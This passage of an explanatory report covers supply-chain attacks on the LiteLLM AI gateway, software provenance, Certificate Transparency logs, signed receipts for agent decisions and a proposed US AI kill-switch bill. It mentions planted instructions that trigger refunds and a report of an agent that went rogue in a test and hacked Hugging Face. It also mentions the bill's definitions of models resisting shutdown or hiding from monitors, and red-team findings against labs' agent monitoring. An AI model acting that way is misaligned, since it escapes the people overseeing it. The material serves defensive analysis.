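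Money alone might not have prevented this. Collin needed help, and Jia Tan offered it. A second paid maintainer could have reviewed Jia Tan's work, but a project that hires in a hurry could also hire an attacker. The discovery depended on one engineer, Freund, investigating a half-second delay in logins. Because the code was public, Freund could trace the delay to xz, and other people could review everything Jia Tan had contributed. With a closed product, Freund might only have been able to file a support ticket.

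### From Trivy to LiteLLM in five days

LiteLLM lets a company's programs reach many AI models through one interface. It can also connect agents to MCP tools and to other agents. BerriAI, the start-up that develops it, gives away the main program and sells an enterprise edition and an online service, LiteLLM Cloud. Other projects use LiteLLM as a library, so a developer can install it without choosing to.

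The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source security tool from Aqua Security. Trivy scans software for known weaknesses, and thousands of projects run it automatically before each release. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* points out that a scanner needs broad access to whatever it scans, so an attacker who controls the scanner can read passwords stored there. The table combines Trend Micro's account with dates from Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026).

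| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late February | An intruder stole an access token from the Trivy project |
| 1 March | Aqua disclosed the theft and began replacing its credentials, but some usable ones remained |
| 19 March | Attackers published a malicious Trivy release and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on its add-on for GitHub |
| 20 to 23 March | They used stolen credentials to reach dozens of JavaScript packages and tools from Checkmarx, another security company |
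| 24 March | They published LiteLLM 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later |
| 27 March | They published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for telephone services |

Trivy kept producing normal scan results after the attackers changed it, so its users had no obvious reason to worry. Researchers attribute the campaign to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, gave three reasons why the Trivy breach spread to LiteLLM. The project installed Trivy without fixing a particular version, ran every step of its release process in the same environment, and permanently stored the passwords for publishing releases there. The malicious Trivy could therefore read those passwords, and the attackers used them to upload their own packages directly to PyPI, Python's main software archive. They never changed LiteLLM's public code, so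 anyone who read it carefully on the morning of 24 March would have found nothing wrong.

The discovery was again partly luck. A mistake in the malicious code made computers run out of memory and crash. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, ran into the crash while testing a code-editor plug-in that had installed LiteLLM automatically. Trend Micro thinks the theft could otherwise have continued for days or weeks.

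### Forty minutes or three hours

Accounts differ on how long people could download the two versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) put it at about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gave 2 hours 32 minutes. NHS Digital (2026), the technology body for England's health service, listed start and end times 2 hours 59 minutes apart.

PyPI's figure is more credible than LiteLLM's, because PyPI's staff removed the packages and its first report from a user arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. The download count also fits better. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions and estimated that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute:

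40 minutes × 1,700 = 68,000 installs
152 minutes × 1,700 = 258,400 installs

At the normal rate, 119,000 downloads would have taken more than 40 minutes. Over 152 minutes, that many downloads would be 46% of all installs. PyPI concluded that 40 to 50% of installs did not pin a version and fetched the newest one.

InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported a much lower figure, over 40,000 downloads, but it refers to "a compromised version", so the figure may cover only one of the two. Both figures include automated downloads, so neither is a count of victims.

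The difference matters to anyone checking whether they were exposed. A developer who installed LiteLLM at noon UTC would be safe according to the 40-minute estimate but exposed according to the other two. LiteLLM sensibly told users to check every installation made before 16:00 UTC, by which time it had worked with PyPI to delete the packages.

### What was exposed, and who escaped

The malicious versions collected passwords and keys from the computers they reached, including those for cloud accounts, databases and remote logins, and sent them to the attackers. Going back to an older version of LiteLLM would not undo the theft. Datadog Security Labs advised affected organisations to replace every credential that an affected computer could access, starting with those that could be used to publish software, and to rebuild critical systems from clean copies.

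According to LiteLLM, the compromise didn't affect users of its official container image, which specifies exact versions and didn't use the malicious packages. Also unaffected, it said, were customers of LiteLLM Cloud, people who had built the program from the public code, and people who already had an older version and didn't upgrade that day. Many companies that hosted the gateway in the recommended way were therefore safe. The attackers did steal keys from some developers who had never heard of LiteLLM, because another program had installed it.

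LiteLLM replaced its credentials, paused releases and hired Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, to investigate. Within days, the security firm Veria Labs was auditing the gateway. LiteLLM also compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with the public code and found that all matched. On 30 March it published a clean version through a new process with separate environments for testing and publishing. It also began paying outsiders who reported serious flaws. One of them found a flaw in the code that checks users' keys, which unpaid readers had again missed, and LiteLLM fixed it in April.

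### The second compromise

On 21 October attackers published another malicious version, 1.107.0. This time LiteLLM's own release process built and signed it, so the improvements made after March didn't stop it.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traced the compromise to a configuration file that somebody had put in a public code repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to a tool the company used to run AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. In October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of all the company's code. The agents needed the token only to propose code changes, but it gave its holder full control.

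The project normally required a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, to approve each release. Staff had relaxed that rule the same week because they were publishing more fixes than usual, so the attacker could start the release with one engineer's stolen token and approve it with another's. In its first report, LiteLLM said the attacker had overcome "multiple independent security controls". Two days later, Jensen and Wang acknowledged that the attacker could have removed the approval rule with the owner's token alone, which means the controls weren't really independent of each other.

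The version was on PyPI for 1 hour 43 minutes, and the malicious container images stayed up for almost an hour longer because the company had to wake the people who could remove them. Users who had been safe in March because they ran the official image were at risk in October if they updated it that morning. Customers of the private enterprise release were not affected. The security company Wiz put the number of downloads at about 49,000, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

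### Every key in one place

A gateway is a valuable target because it holds the credentials for everything behind it. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out that a compromised gateway exposes a company's accounts with all its AI providers at once. If the gateway also handles tools, it exposes those too.

The retailer has a good reason to accept this risk, because a gateway keeps the real passwords away from the agents, as OpenShell also does. But the gateway then has to hold those passwords itself. Suppose the retailer has eight agents that use three models and twelve tools between them, and each agent needs one model and two tools. Without a gateway, an attacker who takes over one agent gets three passwords. An attacker who takes over the gateway gets all fifteen, including the payment company's, and can then issue a $4,000 refund directly, bypassing the $500 rule.

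A gateway can leak users' keys without being malicious. On 18 March, six days before the first attack, LiteLLM reported a bug that could copy keys into its logs in readable form. Anyone allowed to read those logs could have taken the keys.

The retailer can limit the damage by making each credential less powerful. It could ask the payment company for a key that can only refund existing orders, with a daily limit that the payment company enforces. Keys that expire after an hour would be of little use to a thief the next day, although a thief who still controlled the gateway could collect new ones. The retailer could also run separate gateways for payments and product questions, though that would take more maintenance. In LiteLLM's case, a token that could only propose changes would probably have stopped the October attack at the first step.

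### One shared service or a thousand private ones

Someone worried by these risks might prefer a gateway that a vendor runs for many customers. Suppose 1,000 organisations have to choose. This example uses illustrative numbers and ignores, for now, how fast each option gets repaired.

| | Chance per year | Victims per breach | Expected victims per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted: an organisation makes a mistake of its own | 2% for each organisation | 1 | 20 |
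| Self-hosted: attackers publish a malicious release | 5% | 100, if a tenth install it | 5 |
| Shared service: attackers breach the vendor | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |

Self-hosting produces 25 expected victims and the shared service 10, because the vendor has specialists most of its customers couldn't afford. But the shared service also has a 1% chance each year of exposing everybody at once. A single retailer might reasonably choose the shared service for its lower average, while a regulator responsible for 1,000 banks may care more about the risk of all of them being exposed in the same year.

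More generally, the shared service has fewer expected victims if

*h* < *s* + *q* × *f*

where *h* is the chance of a breach at the vendor, *s* is each self-hoster's chance of its own mistake, *q* is the expected number of attacks a year that publish malicious releases and *f* is the share of self-hosters who install one in each attack. In the example, the right-hand side is 2.5%. LiteLLM suffered two such attacks in 2026, so *q* would be 2 for that year, and with the same *f* the right-hand side would rise to 22%. An organisation that fixes its versions and waits a few days before updating can bring its own *f* close to zero. That makes the choice depend largely on how carefully the organisation would run its own copy.

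The vendor's risk changes too, because each new customer makes the service more attractive to attack. A vendor that runs the same open-source program could also install a malicious release for all its customers at once. LiteLLM Cloud avoided this in March, but another vendor might not.

### Repairs that reveal the flaw

Shared services have a clearer advantage in repairing flaws quickly. In 2026 LiteLLM fixed a flaw that could let outsiders reach the gateway's management functions in certain installations. The company updated all of LiteLLM Cloud before publishing the details, but self-hosters had to install the new version themselves. How quickly they do that depends on staff time, which is also the main cost of self-hosting.

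AI has made the delay more dangerous. An attacker can give a model the old and new versions of an open-source program and ask which flaw the changes fix. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) wrote in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that the company now assumes attacks will follow the release of a fix, whereas they used to follow the public announcement of the flaw. More people reading public code therefore means more attackers as well as more defenders reading it, and a published fix protects only the users who install it before an attacker works out the flaw.

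On 6 October, LiteLLM privately gave paying customers a fix for a flaw that let an outsider take over the gateway. It published the fix for everyone on 27 October. The 21-day delay did not harm free users, because the flaw affected only installations with an enterprise licence. But the company plans to keep releasing fixes for the most severe flaws to paying customers first, and some of those flaws will presumably affect the free edition. LiteLLM has a better security argument for its delay than Sourcefire had for holding back new Snort rules, but its free users would be in much the same position as Snort's were unless they also get early access. Jensen and colleagues say they are considering how to include them.

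The trial also showed how hard it is to reach self-hosters. LiteLLM had customer lists but still struggled to make sure every customer had heard about the fix and installed it, so the private period ran a week longer than planned. Nobody has such a list for the free edition. Preparing every release twice also took most of the release team's time for three weeks, partly overlapping with the relaxed approval rule.

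### Tying a package to its source

In both LiteLLM attacks, users installed software that didn't match the project's legitimate public code. Several defences aim to prevent or reveal such mismatches.

The simplest protection is to pin a version, which means naming the exact one to install. A good lock file also records each package's hash, so the installer rejects a file whose contents have changed. PyPI warns that a common command, `pip freeze`, doesn't provide this protection because it records only names and version numbers. Version labels on GitHub aren't reliable pins either, because their owners can move them, and the attackers moved 76 of Trivy's. Pinning to the hash of a particular change in the code avoids this problem.

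A pin protects users only until they update, so PyPI also recommends a cooldown, in which the installer ignores any release less than, say, three days old. This gives other people time to discover a malicious release, but it relies on somebody else installing it first and can delay urgent fixes. Some update tools therefore skip the waiting period for security fixes. Waiting can still delay other fixes. FutureSearch (2026), the company whose researcher found the March attack, began staying a release or two behind, and later deployed a version with a billing bug that LiteLLM had fixed three weeks earlier.

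Signed provenance is a digitally signed statement of where a package came from. It typically covers the package's hash, the code repository, the exact version of the code and the process that built it. PyPI supports this through Trusted Publishers, which also replaces permanent publishing passwords with short-lived tokens. If LiteLLM had published signed provenance before March, the attackers' direct uploads would have lacked the usual statement, and installers that required one would have rejected them. Most installers don't require one, so the missing statement might only have looked suspicious to someone who checked.

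Provenance shows which process built a package, but in October the attackers controlled that process and had pointed it at their own repository. A provenance statement that recorded the real source might have revealed the switch, but a valid signature alone would not have. In November LiteLLM stopped using a stored signing key, which leaves one less secret to steal but wouldn't have stopped someone who could start the official release process. Remote attestation wouldn't have helped either, because it could only have confirmed that a server was running the official version 1.107.0.

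With a reproducible build, anyone can check the package without trusting that process. The project arranges its software so that the same code and tools always produce an identical package. An outsider then builds the package from the public code and tests whether

H(*B*(*c*, *e*)) = H(*package*)

Here *c* is the public code, *e* is the exact set of build tools, *B* is the build process and H is the hash function. If the hashes differ, the published package contains something that didn't come from the public code. After the March attack, LiteLLM did a manual version of this check by comparing 20 releases with its repository. The same comparison would have exposed all three malicious releases if somebody had done it before users installed them.

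Linux distributors built their xz packages from the release archive, which contained a file that was missing from the public repository and was needed to activate the backdoor. An outsider who repeated the build from the same archive would have obtained an identical package, including the backdoor. Comparing the archive with the repository could have revealed the extra file, although such archives often contain some additional files for innocent reasons.

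| Defence | Heartbleed | xz | LiteLLM in March | LiteLLM in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Only if the pinned version predated the flaw | Yes, if pinned to an older version | Yes | Yes |
| Three-day cooldown | No | No, discovery took 34 days | Yes | Yes |
| Signed provenance | No | No, a trusted maintainer made the release | Yes, if installers required it | Only if it recorded the real source and someone checked |
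| Rebuilding from the public repository | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Paid audit of the public code | Probably | Perhaps | No | No |

An organisation that relies on an open-source gateway needs both package checks and audits. None of the package checks would have helped with Heartbleed, because OpenSSL's packages contained exactly what its developers had published. An audit was the right remedy for Heartbleed, but it would have done nothing about the malicious LiteLLM packages.

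### Who pays for the checking

Pins and cooldowns take staff time, but the tools are free. A retailer with one gateway could set them up in an afternoon, though somebody would then have to decide when to update. Revoking one exposed key and giving its agents a token with fewer permissions would have been LiteLLM's most useful measures against the October attack, and would have taken even less work.

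Checks that protect everyone are harder to fund. Suppose an audit costs $100,000 and saves 10,000 users an average of $50 each. It would save $500,000 in total, but no single user would gain enough to justify paying for it alone. OpenSSL's users were in this position until Heartbleed prompted 13 companies to contribute.

PyPI depends on similar support. Alpha-Omega, a fund backed by large technology companies, pays for the two security specialists who handled the LiteLLM and Telnyx attacks. Two specialists can't inspect all of the 700 to 800 new projects added to PyPI every day, so PyPI relies on outside researchers to report malicious packages. It received 13 reports about LiteLLM in March.

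LiteLLM can pay for audits and rewards from its sales to companies, and free users also benefit when these uncover flaws. This funding is more stable than donations, but it means paying customers are protected first, as they were with the early fix in October and the unaffected enterprise release.

Once a project has made its builds reproducible, one organisation can independently rebuild each release and publish the hash for all other users to check their copies against. The retailer could ask its gateway's vendor to make the gateway's builds reproducible, then split the cost of a rebuilding service with a few other customers. They should run the service on machines that the vendor doesn't control, and configure their installers to reject any release whose hash doesn't match.

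## Certificate Transparency: public records of what checkpoint operators do

Published hashes let a gateway's customers confirm which software they are running, but not what the gateway's operator does with it. Browser makers had a similar problem with certificate authorities, the private organisations that vouch for websites' identities. They now require those authorities to publish every certificate they issue.

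When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, signed by an authority, stating that a particular encryption key belongs to the bank's domain name. Browsers come with a list of trusted authorities and generally accept a certificate for any domain from any of them. Each authority is therefore a checkpoint for the whole web, and a careless one puts everyone at risk.

An intruder entered the network of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July, according to the official investigation report, Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012). DigiNotar noticed nine days later, revoked the false certificates it knew about and believed it had contained the breach. But it had missed one for google.com, which attackers used for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Fox-IT identified 531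 false certificates but couldn't rule out more, because DigiNotar had kept its logs on the servers the intruder controlled and the intruder had tampered with them. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which effectively ended its certificate business, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*.

### How the logs work

Three Google engineers, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, proposed moving the record out of the authority's hands:

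1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority signs a draft and sends it to one or more public logs. A false draft counts as a false certificate, so the authority can't excuse it as unfinished.
2. The log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed period.
3. The website presents the timestamp with its certificate, and the browser refuses a certificate that lacks one. Browser makers often require at least two timestamps, according to a 2026 draft at the IETF, which standardises internet protocols.
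4. At regular intervals, the log adds its new entries and signs a single hash that covers everything in it.
5. Anyone can download the entries and look for certificates that a domain's owner never requested. Log operators may not put conditions on access.

The logs help detect false certificates but don't prevent them. DigiNotar's intruder could have submitted the google.com certificate and received a timestamp, but Google could then have spotted it in the log instead of learning about it weeks later. To keep connections fast, the browser accepts the timestamp without waiting for proof that the certificate is in the log. The timestamp is the log operator's signed promise to add the certificate, so it is evidence against the operator if the certificate is never added.

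### Proving that an entry is there

Each log arranges its entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. It hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains:

entry: H(0x00 ‖ *entry*)
pair: H(0x01 ‖ *left* ‖ *right*)

H is the hash function SHA-256, whose output is always 32 bytes. The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. With seven entries, the tree looks like this:

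```
                    root
                 /        \
              k              l
            /   \          /   \
          g       h       i     j
         / \     / \     / \    |
        a   b   c   d   e   f   |
entry   1   2   3   4   5   6   7
```

To prove that entry 4 is in the tree, the log supplies only *c*, *g* and *l*. An auditor who has entry 4 works upwards:

*d* = H(0x00 ‖ *entry 4*)
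*h* = H(0x01 ‖ *c* ‖ *d*)
*k* = H(0x01 ‖ *g* ‖ *h*)
*root* = H(0x01 ‖ *k* ‖ *l*)

If the result equals the log's signed root, the entry is in the log. To fake a proof, the log's operator would have to find different inputs that give the same SHA-256 hash, which nobody knows how to do.

Each level of the tree has about half as many hashes as the level below it, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ hashes. For a billion entries, that is 30 hashes of 32 bytes, or 960 bytes. With a simple hash chain, such as the one in Microsoft's toolkit, an auditor connecting an early entry to the latest hash would have to process every entry in between, which could be nearly a billion.

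### Proving that the past is unchanged

A log's operator could still delete an embarrassing entry, rebuild the tree and sign a new root. Auditors guard against this by saving old roots and asking for a consistency proof, which shows that the old tree is the beginning of the new one.

Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had four entries. That root was *k*. Now that the log has seven, it supplies *l*, and the auditor checks that

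H(0x01 ‖ *k* ‖ *l*) = *new root*

If the log had changed any of the first four entries, the new tree would contain a different hash in place of *k*, and the check would fail. Other sizes need a few more hashes. If the auditor saved the root at six entries, the log supplies *i*, *j* and *k*. The auditor combines *k* and *i* to get the old root, then uses all three to get the new one. The log supplies at most ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 1 hashes, which for a billion entries is 31, or 992 bytes.

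A dishonest log could also keep two trees and show one to browsers and the other to website owners. Each tree would pass every test on its own, so people have to compare the roots they receive to discover the deception.

### How the logs caught Symantec

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, an authority owned by Symantec, signed a draft certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported four days later that Google had found the certificate in the public logs. Symantec said it came from an internal test. The certificate was valid for only one day, and Google had no reason to think users had been put at risk.

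Symantec then reported 23 test certificates that it had issued without the domain owners' knowledge. Google found several more using only the logs and "a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). Symantec audited again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google required Symantec to log all new certificates from June 2016.

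In January 2017 an independent researcher searched the logs and found more certificates that looked suspicious. Symantec first counted 127. By March, Google put the number at 30,000 or more, issued over several years. The increase came mainly from Symantec's answers to Google's questions, so searching the logs prompted the investigation but didn't reveal the full scale.

Symantec had issued more than 30% of all valid certificates in early 2015, so an immediate ban would have broken a large part of the web. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set out a gradual ban instead, starting with older certificates in April 2018 and extending to nearly all the rest that October. Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert, a competitor. Some people on Google's public forum complained that the plan punished website owners who had done nothing wrong. Others answered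 that a browser can't safely trust any certificate from an authority that has broken the rules.

Google was not a neutral party, because it owned the domain, made the browser and ran one of the two logs that held the draft. DigiCert ran the other. But nobody had to trust either company's account of what had happened, because Thawte had signed the draft.

Browser makers now enforce logging automatically. IdenTrust, another authority, once used a log that browsers didn't yet accept, and some of its customers got an error message until it fixed the mistake. Chrome's rules required authorities to log all their web certificates by 15 June 2026, according to DigiCert.

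### Let's Encrypt

The logs made authorities easier to watch, but many website owners still had no certificate. Most authorities charged for certificates, often tens or hundreds of dollars a year, and installing one took manual work. Let's Encrypt, which the non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) opened to the public in late 2015, issues them for free. Its software issues a certificate once the applicant passes a test, such as placing a particular file on the website. ISRG publishes this software as open source. The protocol for requesting certificates is also an open standard, as APNIC's *Ten years of Let’s Encrypt* (2026) notes, so a website can move to another authority that supports it without changing how it makes requests.

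Let's Encrypt issued its millionth certificate in March 2016 and was often issuing ten million a day by late 2025 (ISRG, 2025). By then it served more than 700 million websites, according to *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025). Aas also says that browsers loaded 39% of pages over encrypted connections when Let's Encrypt began, and now load over 95% that way in many parts of the world. The overall figure for Firefox is lower, at about 80% (Willison, 2025). Aas acknowledges that Let's Encrypt can't take all the credit. Browser makers also pushed websites to encrypt by labelling unencrypted pages "not secure".

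Let's Encrypt can afford to charge nothing because a computer can run the same test for every website. The test shows only that the applicant controls the domain, so a fraudster with a domain can pass it. A non-profit could offer similar services for agents, such as confirming which company an agent works for or running a public log, but it couldn't cheaply decide whether a customer deserves a $4,000 refund.

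### Signed receipts for agents' decisions

Several proposals would give agents' actions a similar public record. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe AgentBound, a checkpoint that produces a signed receipt for each decision. For the retailer's refund, the receipt might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Refund $4,000 on order 12345 |
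| Rules | Version 3, with its hash |
| Does the agent have permission to use the refund tool? | Yes |
| What do the owner's rules require? | Review |
| Decision | Hold for a person's approval |
| Signatures | The agent's, then AgentBound's over the whole receipt |

An auditor can later fetch version 3 of the rules, check its hash and rerun the decision. A different answer would show that the checkpoint hadn't followed its rules. Kaul and colleagues have not yet published test results. Their design assumes that nobody steals the signing keys and that every receipt reaches a log that nobody can rewrite.

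A hash tree could provide that log. *Right to History* (2026) uses one to record agents' actions, and *Mandato* (2026) adds regular tree roots with trusted timestamps, so an auditor doesn't have to take the operator's word that the log is intact. But agents differ from websites in ways that weaken the comparison.

**Agents' records are private.** Every visitor to a website receives its certificate, so publishing it reveals little. A refund record, like a Langfuse trace, may contain private details. The retailer could publish only a hash, but a plain hash can still leak information. If a record contained just one of 100,000 order numbers and an amount up to $4,000 in cents, there would be 40 billion possibilities, and a good graphics card could try them all in a few seconds. The retailer should therefore add a long random number *s* to each record and publish

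H(*s* ‖ *record*)

It would reveal *s* and the record only to someone entitled to check them, but strangers could then no longer spot false entries. Google recognised the false google.com certificate because it could read the entry and knew it hadn't requested that certificate. The customer and the payment company are best placed to notice a false refund entry. The retailer could send each customer the record, the random number and the proof with the refund.

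**Nobody can compel agents' operators to log.** A website without an acceptable certificate loses its visitors because a few browser makers control how nearly everyone reaches websites. Agents have no equivalent of the browser. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) acknowledges that no service has adopted the receipts it proposes or currently has a reason to. It suggests that regulators could require receipts, or that payment systems could settle only transactions that come with one. The second idea is closer to what browsers do. A payment company could refuse any refund that lacked a log's signed timestamp, though it would risk losing the retailer to a competitor that didn't require one.

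**A log proves only what somebody entered in it.** Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a policy engine that saves each decision before announcing it. In 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, such as a crashed database or a full disk, the log contained every decision that the engine had announced. Shaw then let the database confirm entries before they were safely on disk. Crashes erased the records of seven announced decisions over five runs, but the hash chain still verified every time, because losing the newest entries shortens the chain without breaking the links between the remaining ones.

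Saving first limits speed. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log could typically handle 58.5 decisions a second with acceptable delays. That is plenty for the retailer, whose 100,000 complaints a month would average about 0.4 decisions a second even if each complaint needed ten decisions. But Shaw assumes the operator is honest, and a dishonest one could delete the newest entries before sending their hash to anyone outside. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* makes the deployer responsible for protecting the log, so the retailer would be in charge of records that could be used as evidence against it.

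In Figuera's design, the payment company, rather than anyone on the agent's side, records each refund request. It signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and sends it to a public log. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, not counting the time to send it. The agent can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the payment company's key. However, the payment company could still issue a false one, and an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt. The log could also return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and those ten would pass every check. The design mainly protects the owner, and a regulator would need its own access. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt for the regulator as well, but has not built this.

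### What an auditor could check from published hashes

Suppose the retailer's gateway puts every decision into a hash tree and sends the signed root to several outside organisations each hour. A regulator or outside assessor could then check quite a lot without copying the whole log:

| What the auditor wants to know | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Has the retailer edited this record since logging it? | Hash the record with its random number and follow the proof to the published root |
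| Has the retailer removed or changed other entries? | Ask for a consistency proof between two saved roots |
| Did the supervisor approve the $4,000 before the payment? | Check that a root published before the payment already covers the approval |
| Did the gateway follow its rules? | Rerun the decision with the version of the rules that the record names |
| Did every refund get a record? | Compare the log with the payment company's list, because hashes can't show this |
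| Was the furniture broken? | Look at photographs or ask the customer, because hashes can't show this either |

The auditor can also choose which records to inspect, so the retailer can't offer only its best ones. The formula for readers of public code applies here too. If 1% of the records break a rule, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. In a log of a million decisions, each proof needs at most 20 hashes, so the proofs for all 300 records come to under 200 kilobytes. The retailer has to keep the records as well as the hashes, because a hash without its record shows only that something once existed. Shaw notes that the EU's AI Act requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.

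The auditor has to compare the log with the payment company's list in both directions. A record without a payment may be harmless. Shaw found 287 requests that the engine had recorded but never answered, and Wang (2026) warns in *ZeroGate* that a receipt can survive a crash even though the action never took place. It is more serious when a payment has no record. If the payment company lists 1,204 refunds and the log has approvals for only 1,201 of them, the auditor can identify the other three and ask the retailer about them.

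## Developers, deployers, outside assessors or the state: who should run the checkpoints

The retailer could ignore the auditor's question about those three refunds unless a contract or law required it to answer. Whoever runs a checkpoint decides what it blocks, who may read its log and when to switch it off. For powerful agents, that could be the model's developer, the organisation that deploys the agent, an outside assessor or a government. A bill before the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would involve both developers and the government. Large AI companies would have to keep the means to stop their models, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order them to use it.

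Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had announced that one of its agents went rogue during a security test and triggered a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, according to *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026).

### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a print dated 13 July, covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

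DHS would have to write rules for these companies within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Each company would need to be technically able to stop its model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it.

An incident counts if the model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. A "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, also counts.

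That definition sets no minimum level of damage. Taken literally, it could cover a model that issues a $450 refund because of a planted instruction. DHS could hardly shut down a model for that, because the bill requires a proportionate response, but the company might have to report every such case it learned about. It might never learn about many of them, because the evidence would be in the retailer's log and the bill doesn't require the retailer to pass it on.

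Only the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the department's cybersecurity agency, could give an emergency order. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their agreement or a judge's. The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and warn users where practicable. The department would check that the company had complied and report to Congress.

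The fine for defying an order could reach $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would still earn more each day than it was fined, so the fine alone might not persuade the largest companies to comply. DHS could also ask the Attorney General to take a noncompliant company to court.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same thresholds and penalties for the version Lieu introduced. That version was still with the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. After that, someone would have to reintroduce it, though by then Lieu will be in the leadership that sets the House's agenda.

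The bill might not have applied to the July breach that preceded it. Broadband Breakfast points out that a covered incident has to occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", but the breach began during a test that used an unreleased OpenAI model. DHS could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agent reached another company's systems. The unreleased model is a bigger obstacle, because the bill applies to companies that offer the technology to third parties.

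### Models that anyone can download

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Some developers publish them, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can then run the model without the developer's knowledge. The bill covers some of these copies, because a company can qualify by running a model that someone else trained. The table applies the two tests to invented cases, assuming the model cost more than $100 million to train.

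| Who runs the model | Would the bill apply? |
|---|---|
| A developer that earns $2 billion from its own online service | Yes |
| A cloud company that earns $600 million from hosting a model another company published | Yes |
| A hundred smaller hosts that earn $20 million each from the same model | No, although together they also earn $2 billion |
| The retailer, which runs the published model on its own servers for its refund agent | Almost certainly not, because it earns its money from furniture |

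DHS could therefore switch off a published model at the largest hosts but not on the retailer's servers. The bill would require the department to update the definitions every year and to consider how companies release their models' weights when it does. Lowering the revenue threshold would bring more hosts under the bill, but DHS still couldn't retrieve a file that thousands of people have copied.

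A developer that sells access to a model and also publishes its weights would face a harder problem. The bill requires it to be able to "shut down such technology", but leaves DHS to decide whether that means every copy or only the developer's own service. If it means every copy, the developer couldn't comply, and large companies would in effect have to stop publishing weights. If it means only the service, downloaded copies would keep running during an emergency.

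When an agent uses a downloaded model, parties other than the model's developer control the remaining checkpoints. The retailer can still block a refund at its gateway, the payment company can still reject it, and a host that uses hardware monitors could cut the agent off from the model. An open-source gateway is useful because it works whether or not the developer is willing or able to help.

### What the developer can see

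A developer that runs its own service processes every request its customers' agents send to the model. If an attacker sends the same planted instruction to 200 shops, each shop may notice one strange complaint, but the developer can find all 200 and block the pattern for every customer. The developer also knows the model's weaknesses best and can retrain it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a reason for keeping some of this work inside the company. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A developer can use that information to run a checkpoint without revealing it to anybody.

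A developer that runs the checkpoints is judging its own product. Blocking a customer's agent loses revenue, and announcing a serious fault may lose the customer. Even a well-intentioned developer can have flaws in its monitoring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had one staff member spend three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring, and published the result in March. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and published in October. Both exercises found several new vulnerabilities.

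Developers also lack the retailer's information. OpenAI or Anthropic could recognise a planted instruction in a complaint, but neither would know that the retailer's limit is $500 or whether order 12345 exists. A developer's check can therefore supplement the refund gateway but can't replace it.

### Why a deployer might loosen its own rules

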